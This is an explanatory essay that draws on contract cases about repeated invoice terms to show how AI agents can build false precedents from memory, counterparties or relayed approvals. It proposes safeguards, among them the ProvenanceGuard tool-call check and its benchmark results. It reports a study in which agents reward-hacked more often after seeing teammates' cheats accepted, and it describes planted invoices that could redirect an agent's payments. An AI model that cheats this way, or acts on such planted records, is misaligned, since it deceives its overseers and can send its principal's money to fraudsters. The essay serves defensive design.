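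The evidence against TSL was unusually strong. TSL had twice asked Step-Saver to sign agreements with similar disclaimers, and it kept selling to Step-Saver after each refusal. Step-Saver's president testified that he had objected to the licence and that TSL had assured him it didn't apply to his company. TSL had also ignored the licence's ban on transferring the software, which would have stopped Step-Saver from reselling any copies.

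### 330 invoices and no objection

The Ninth Circuit's *In re CFLC, Inc* (1999) concerned a freight company, Expeditors, that sent its customer Everex about 330 invoices over 17 months. The small print on the back gave Expeditors a lien on any Everex property in its hands, for any debt that Everex owed it. A lien lets a creditor hold someone's property, and sometimes sell it, to recover a debt. Everex never signed, discussed or objected to the lien term. When Everex filed for bankruptcy in January 1993, Expeditors was holding goods worth about $81,000 and claimed about $43,000 on 68 unpaid invoices.

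The court followed *Step-Saver* and ruled against Expeditors. Past dealings can help show what the parties meant by an agreement, but they can't create one the parties never made. California law already gave a carrier a lien on goods for the cost of carrying those same goods. Expeditors claimed a much broader lien in its invoices, and nothing in an ordinary shipping contract implied it.

Another court had enforced identical wording against Wang, a different customer. But Wang and Expeditors had negotiated two written contracts about their shipments, and Expeditors had also put the wording in two credit applications and a bid. The Ninth Circuit thought these contacts went well beyond sending invoices.

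### Nine confirmations for apple powder

The Seventh Circuit did give weight to repetition in *Schulze and Burch Biscuit Company v. Tree Top, Inc.* (1987). Schulze ordered 40,000 pounds of dried apple powder by telephone, and Tree Top's broker sent a confirmation form under which all disputes would go to arbitration "in the usual manner". Schulze sued, alleging that the powder contained so many apple stems and wood splinters that it clogged a production line, and Tree Top asked the court to send the dispute to arbitration.

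The broker had sent a similar form in at least nine earlier sales, and Schulze had never objected. The court held that Schulze had ample notice that the tenth form would probably contain the clause, and that Schulze could have kept the clause out by objecting.

These two companies had no usual manner of arbitrating, though the phrase "in the usual manner" suggests they did. The broker testified that he had probably copied the words from another form. When asked which trade association he had in mind, he named one in Hamburg. The trial judge chose the American Arbitration Association, because a federal statute requires courts to name an arbitrator when the parties haven't. An agent that finds "the usual terms" in a supplier's email has no such statute to rely on, and should first check whether any usual terms exist.

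### What separates the cases

The courts were partly answering different questions. Under section 2-207 of the UCC, when merchants agree on a sale and one of them then sends a form with an extra term, that term normally becomes part of the contract unless it materially alters the deal or the other side objects. In *Schulze*, the nine earlier forms helped show that an arbitration clause would not be an unfair surprise, and so was not a material alteration. In *Step-Saver*, the warranty disclaimer clearly was a material alteration, and the question was whether repetition could make it part of the contract anyway. A buyer may know that a seller wants a term without having agreed to it. *CFLC* concerned services, so section 2-207 didn't apply.

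Some of the conflict remains. In a footnote, the Third Circuit criticised *Schulze* because neither company had ever taken any action on arbitration. By contrast, the buyer in the Illinois case that *Schulze* relied on had knowingly paid 24 invoices that included the disputed charges.

The Seventh Circuit, which had decided *Schulze*, soon limited it in *Trans-Aire International, Inc. v. Northern Adhesive Company, Inc* (1989). A van conversion company had to repair more than 500 vehicles after glue it bought failed in hot weather. Its twelve purchase orders had included a clause requiring the supplier to cover such losses. The court refused to enforce the clause, explaining that a term can be a material alteration because it causes hardship, even if it surprises nobody. Arbitration only moves a dispute to another forum, whereas this clause could have cost the supplier a great deal of money.

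Yet in *Waukesha Foundry, Inc. v. Industrial Engineering, Inc.* (1996), the Seventh Circuit held a buyer to a term that took away important rights. Waukesha had sent the buyer, Industrial Engineering, 234 packing slips and 234 invoices that limited its remedies for faulty castings. Industrial had used the remedies that the terms allowed, returning some castings for replacement and asking for credit on others it had repaired. The court treated this, along with Industrial's years of silence, as consent. The credits are weaker evidence of consent than they seem, because Industrial's president testified that the two companies had negotiated them.

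| Case | Forms sent | Term | Response | Did it bind? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Schulze* | At least 9 | Arbitration | No objection | Yes |
| *Trans-Aire* | 12 | Supplier covers losses | No express agreement | No |
| *Step-Saver* | One on each of 142 boxes | No warranties | Objected and refused to sign | No |
| *CFLC* | About 330 | Lien for all debts | No objection | No |
| *Waukesha* | 468 | Limited remedies | Used the remedies | Yes |

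Silence was enough for a term that placed little burden on the other side, but a more burdensome term needed some sign that the other side had accepted it or acted on it. The number of forms doesn't explain the results.

A little probability shows why the number matters so little. A company that prints a term on every form will do so whether or not its customers accept it, so the printing is no evidence of acceptance. The customer's silence might be. Suppose a customer who dislikes the term has a 2% chance of noticing it and objecting each time an invoice arrives. If every invoice gave a fresh chance, 330 silent responses would make the odds that the customer accepts the term nearly 800 times higher:

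(1/0.98)³³⁰ ≈ 786

But someone who skips the small print on the first invoice will probably skip it on the rest. If 2% of the customers who dislike the term read it and object, and the other 98% never look, then silence multiplies the odds that a customer doesn't mind the term by only 1/0.98, or about 1.02, whether it follows one invoice or 330.

### Who could create a false precedent for an agent

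A *counterparty* (the other side in a deal) can repeat a claim until it looks like a shared understanding. For example, Halden could write "5% late fee, as agreed" on every invoice, and an agent that always pays on time would have no occasion to dispute it. After a year, the agent's memory might contain twelve copies of the claim and a summary stating that the company has agreed to the fee, even though the copies are evidence only that Halden wants the fee.

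A counterparty can also change a practice in small steps. If Halden raised its 4,000-euro invoice by 5% every month, the nineteenth increase would take it past 9,800 euros. An agent that compares each invoice with the previous payment would never detect a large increase. It should compare the invoice with the last amount the manager knowingly approved.

*The agent itself* can create a false precedent without intending to deceive. It may record a suggestion that the user never took up, a mistake that HABIT-Bench tests for. It may write "the manager didn't object" in one summary and shorten it to "the manager approved" in the next. Or it may depart from a practice once, for a good reason, and then repeat the departure. For example, if the manager's mailbox is full and the agent sends a receipt to an assistant instead, it may treat the assistant as the usual recipient in later sessions.

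Agents that work in teams can pick up precedents from each other. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026) reports 17 experiments on reward hacking, or cheating to get a good score instead of doing the task. They involved 20,111 agents built on six frontier models. Agents cheated much more often when they had seen a teammate's cheat accepted than when they worked alone. The proposed explanation is that agents take acceptance in a shared record as a sign of what the group tolerates. Warnings from honest agents reduced the cheating. The experiments tested rule-breaking rather than vague instructions, but an agent that treats a teammate's accepted shortcut as permission could make the same mistake with a payment.

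*An outsider* with no part in the relationship may plant a false record where the agent will later find it.

### Approvals that arrive through another agent

Suppose a scheduling agent tells the accounts agent that the manager has approved the Halden payment. Under Anthropic's constitution for Claude, if another AI agent relays an approval that it has no authority to give itself, Claude should treat the message as a report that someone gave approval, not as the approval. The authority to approve also cannot grow as agents delegate work to one another. Claude should check consequential approvals against other available information, particularly when the action would be harmful or impossible to reverse.

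So the accounts agent should look for the manager's own message or ask the manager. If the manager had allowed the scheduling agent to approve supplier payments of up to 5,000 euros, the scheduling agent could approve an ordinary 4,100-euro invoice directly, but not one for 9,800 euros.

The rule concerns single approvals, but the same reasoning applies to practices. Ten relayed approvals are ten reports that the manager approved something, and all ten may come from one mistaken note. If the accounts agent stores them as "approved", a later session will see a long record of approvals and no sign that the manager was barely involved.

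### What the law does, and what software could do instead

Commercial law has several safeguards against one-sided or misleading precedents, but each relies on assumptions about the people involved that often fail for an AI agent.

| Legal safeguard | What it prevents | Does its premise hold for an agent? | Design that could do similar work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint conduct | One side creating a practice alone | Often not, because a log may show only what the agent did | Mark each record with its source |
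| Knowledge and a chance to object | Treating an unaware person's silence as consent | Only if the principal saw the conduct and could stop it | Store acceptance apart from silence |
| Notice against unfair surprise | One side producing a trade custom at trial without warning | No, because the agent acts without a hearing | Show practices to the user for correction |
| Good faith | Dishonest use of a pattern | Not for a thief, and honest memory errors would still get through | Keep the log outside the agent's control and confirm claims independently |
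| Reservation of rights | A favour turning into a concession | Only if the agent keeps the reservation with the event | Store the limit with the record and add an expiry date |
| No-waiver clause | Conduct overriding a written term | Only if the agent can still see the clause | Keep fixed rules where the agent can't change or lose them |

The New York State Senate's text defines a course of dealing as requiring conduct "between the parties", so one party's habit alone isn't enough. An agent could apply the same test if each record showed whether it came from the principal, a counterparty, another agent or the agent's own inference. The system must keep that information when it summarises several records into one. Shortening "Halden's invoices mention a late fee, and the manager has never confirmed it" to "late fee agreed" is dangerous because it presents an unconfirmed fee as an agreed one.

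A record should also show whether the principal accepted the conduct in words, saw it and said nothing, objected, or never saw it. Only the first two support a practice, and silence supports it less than explicit acceptance. Developers can start from existing work, since Lu and colleagues built HabitusMem around similar fields, and HABIT-Bench includes whether the user endorsed each habit.

Section 1-303(g) of the UCC requires advance notice only from a party that wants to prove a usage of trade. This is probably because a company may never have heard of a trade custom but can hardly claim surprise at past dealings it took part in. This reasoning doesn't carry over to agents, because a user may have no idea what an agent has done on their behalf. The agent should therefore also give notice of practices from its own dealings with the user. It could show the user a short list, with entries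 such as "I pay Halden from the operating account and send you a receipt", and let the user correct it. Users would soon stop reading a long weekly list, so the agent should show a practice when it is new, has changed or is about to matter.

The UCC requires good faith, meaning honesty and observing reasonable standards of fair dealing, in every contract it covers. This gives a court a reason to rule against someone who deliberately created a misleading pattern. But an agent usually can't judge a stranger's honesty from an invoice, and its own summary can be wrong without anyone being dishonest. Independent confirmation works in both cases because it doesn't depend on anyone's motives.

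Section 1-308 lets a party go along with the other side's way of performing without losing the rights it explicitly reserves. Words like "without prejudice" or "under protest" are enough. When a user reserves a right by adding "just this once", the agent should store those words in the same record as the act they limit. If it keeps them in a separate note, a later search may find the act without the limit.

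No-waiver clauses can fail to protect the party that relies on them. In *In re Hart Ski*, the purchase order required a signed document for any waiver to bind the buyer and barred the seller's forms from adding terms. The buyer argued that this excluded the arbitration clause in the seller's confirmation, but the court was not persuaded. Software can enforce a rule more strictly. For example, a company can set its payment system to block every payment to an unconfirmed bank account, whatever past exceptions the agent remembers.

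Expiry dates have no exact equivalent among these safeguards, but they limit how long a mistake can last. Like the permissions that end with a subtask, a practice can lapse unless someone renews it. Suppose an agent is 95% sure that a practice reflects what its principal wants, and that each month there is a 2% chance that the principal's wishes change without the agent's knowledge. After *t* months, its confidence should be

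0.95 × 0.98ᵗ

Under the cost rule for questions, if a mistake costs 20 euros and a question costs 5, the agent can keep acting while its confidence is above 75%. It can then rely on the practice for about 11 months before it should ask again. If a mistake costs 50 euros, the threshold is 90% and the agent should ask again after two months. At 200 euros, it should ask straight away. The percentages are invented, but a single expiry date for every practice would be a poor choice.

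Nothing in current agent design fully replaces a judge who hears both sides. A second model could review the agent's records, but it may rely on the same false note. Review also may not deter bad conduct. In the reward-hacking experiments, many agents still cheated even though an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat.

Damages have no direct counterpart either, since an agent has no money to lose. Its developer or the company that uses it could promise to cover losses, which would help the victim but would not make the agent more careful unless someone changed the agent as a result. Most of the checking therefore has to happen before the agent acts.

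### Checking where an action comes from

She and colleagues, whose definition of an underspecified request appeared at the start, built one such check. ProvenanceGuard examines an agent's proposed tool call before the software carries it out, and blocks the call unless it can trace the call to evidence in the agent's context. It ignores tools that only look up information and checks those that change something, such as tools for sending money or editing files. It has three stages:

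1. *Tool.* Does the chosen tool help with the task? If the user wants to request 30 dollars from Daniel, a tool that sends him money fails.
2. *Parameters.* Can each value come from the user's request or an earlier tool result? An amount of 300 dollars fails if the user wrote 30. The stage skips values that the agent is supposed to compose, such as the body of an email.
3. *Interpretation.* Is this the only action that the context supports? A model answers without seeing what the agent proposed, so that it doesn't simply find reasons for the agent's choice. If it finds more than one supported action, the system stops the agent.

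She and colleagues tested ProvenanceGuard with eleven language models on recorded agent runs. They compared it with a direct question to a model about whether the action was misaligned, and with a single prompt that described all the provenance checks at once. One set of runs came from Agent-SafetyBench and consisted mostly of requests with missing information. The other came from WorkBench, a benchmark of office tasks. The averages across the eleven models were as follows:

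| Measure (lower is better) | Direct question | Single provenance prompt | ProvenanceGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned runs missed, Agent-SafetyBench | 44.3% | 14.7% | 2.1% |
| Misaligned runs missed, WorkBench | 32.4% | 20.9% | 18.7% |
| Aligned runs stopped, Agent-SafetyBench | 10.9% | 12.0% | 14.5% |
| Successful runs stopped, WorkBench | 31.2% | 36.8% | 13.0% |

The improvement on requests with missing information was large and held for every model. GPT-5 missed 27.3% of the misaligned runs when asked directly and 2.6% with ProvenanceGuard. Results on WorkBench were mixed. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both did worse with the three stages, with GPT-5 missing 7.4% instead of 2.3%. These models are no longer the newest, and the structure may help stronger models less with ordinary mistakes.

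The increase in wrongly stopped runs from 10.9% to 14.5% was not statistically significant, but the comparison had only 34 runs, too few to rule out a real increase. ProvenanceGuard also averaged 3.6 model calls per case and cost about 1.1 cents, compared with 0.3 cents for the direct question. That cost is negligible for checking a payment, but the delay of several seconds could be annoying in a fast conversation.

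ProvenanceGuard uses the agent's own plan to determine what each step is for, so a bad plan can make a bad action appear justified. The benchmarks didn't record these plans, so She and colleagues had GPT-5 reconstruct them. They studied honest misunderstandings rather than false records, and left long-term memory as a possible extension.

Manufactured precedent exposes a gap in the second stage. It requires that for every parameter *p* with value *v*, there is some piece of evidence *e* from which the value derives:

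DerivedFrom(*p*, *v*, *e*)

The new Halden account number would pass, because the agent read it on the invoice. The system can trace the number perfectly well to a document that a thief may have written. A stricter version would add a condition on who supplied the evidence:

DerivedFrom(*p*, *v*, *e*) and MaySet(source(*e*), *p*)

MaySet holds here only if that source has the authority to set the value. For example, the manager may choose which account the company pays from, but the agent may not rely on an unverified invoice to determine where the money goes.

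The third stage might still stop the payment if the agent has retrieved an earlier invoice, because the context then supports paying either the old account or the new one, and the system should detect the conflict. If the agent has read only the new invoice, the context contains just one account and there is no conflict to detect. The check therefore works better when the agent has already looked at past records, even if it doesn't use them to decide which account to pay.

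### What the six Halden payments settle

The manager's instruction was "Settle the Halden invoice as before", and the agent has six earlier payments to go by. It can use the operating account, as the company did every time, and handle the receipt as before. It can also follow past practice on timing if it always paid on the due date and the receipts gave the date of payment. The manager asked for each payment, saw what the agent had done, and could easily have objected. A mistake on any of these points would also be fairly easy to correct, so the agent doesn't need to ask about them.

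The manager accepted earlier invoices for up to 4,300 euros, but that is little evidence that they would accept one for 9,800. The manager may have ordered extra work and used "as before" with the larger bill in mind, or may not have opened the invoice at all. The agent should look for an explanation of the higher amount before paying. A purchase order from the manager for the extra work would be enough, but a line on the invoice that reads "additional services as agreed" would not, because it comes from whoever wants the money.

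Nor do the payments settle the new bank details. If anything, "as before" points to the old account. An email that announces the change would add little, since a thief who can forge an invoice can forge an email as well. The manager can't settle this from memory either, because only Halden knows where it banks. The agent therefore has two things to find out, and the answers must come from different people. It could write:

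> Halden's new invoice is for 9,800 euros. The last six were between 3,900 and 4,300. Did you order something extra, or is this a new rate? The invoice also gives a new bank account, so could you call Halden on the number from an earlier invoice and check that the account is theirs? I haven't paid anything yet. Once both points are clear, I'll pay from the operating account and send you the receipt.

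If the manager replies only "yes, we had extra work done", the agent knows that the sum is right but not whose account it is. It should keep the payment on hold and repeat its request for a call. If Halden confirms the change, the agent can pay. If Halden knows nothing about a new account, the agent should tell the manager at once that the invoice may be fraudulent, and pay nothing until Halden has confirmed the amount as well.

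The agent should then record the two answers separately. Halden confirmed the bank account by telephone on a certain date, so the agent can pay an ordinary invoice next month to that account without another call. The manager approved 9,800 euros for one piece of extra work, and that approval ended with the payment. If next month's invoice is also for 9,800 euros, the agent should ask the manager again.
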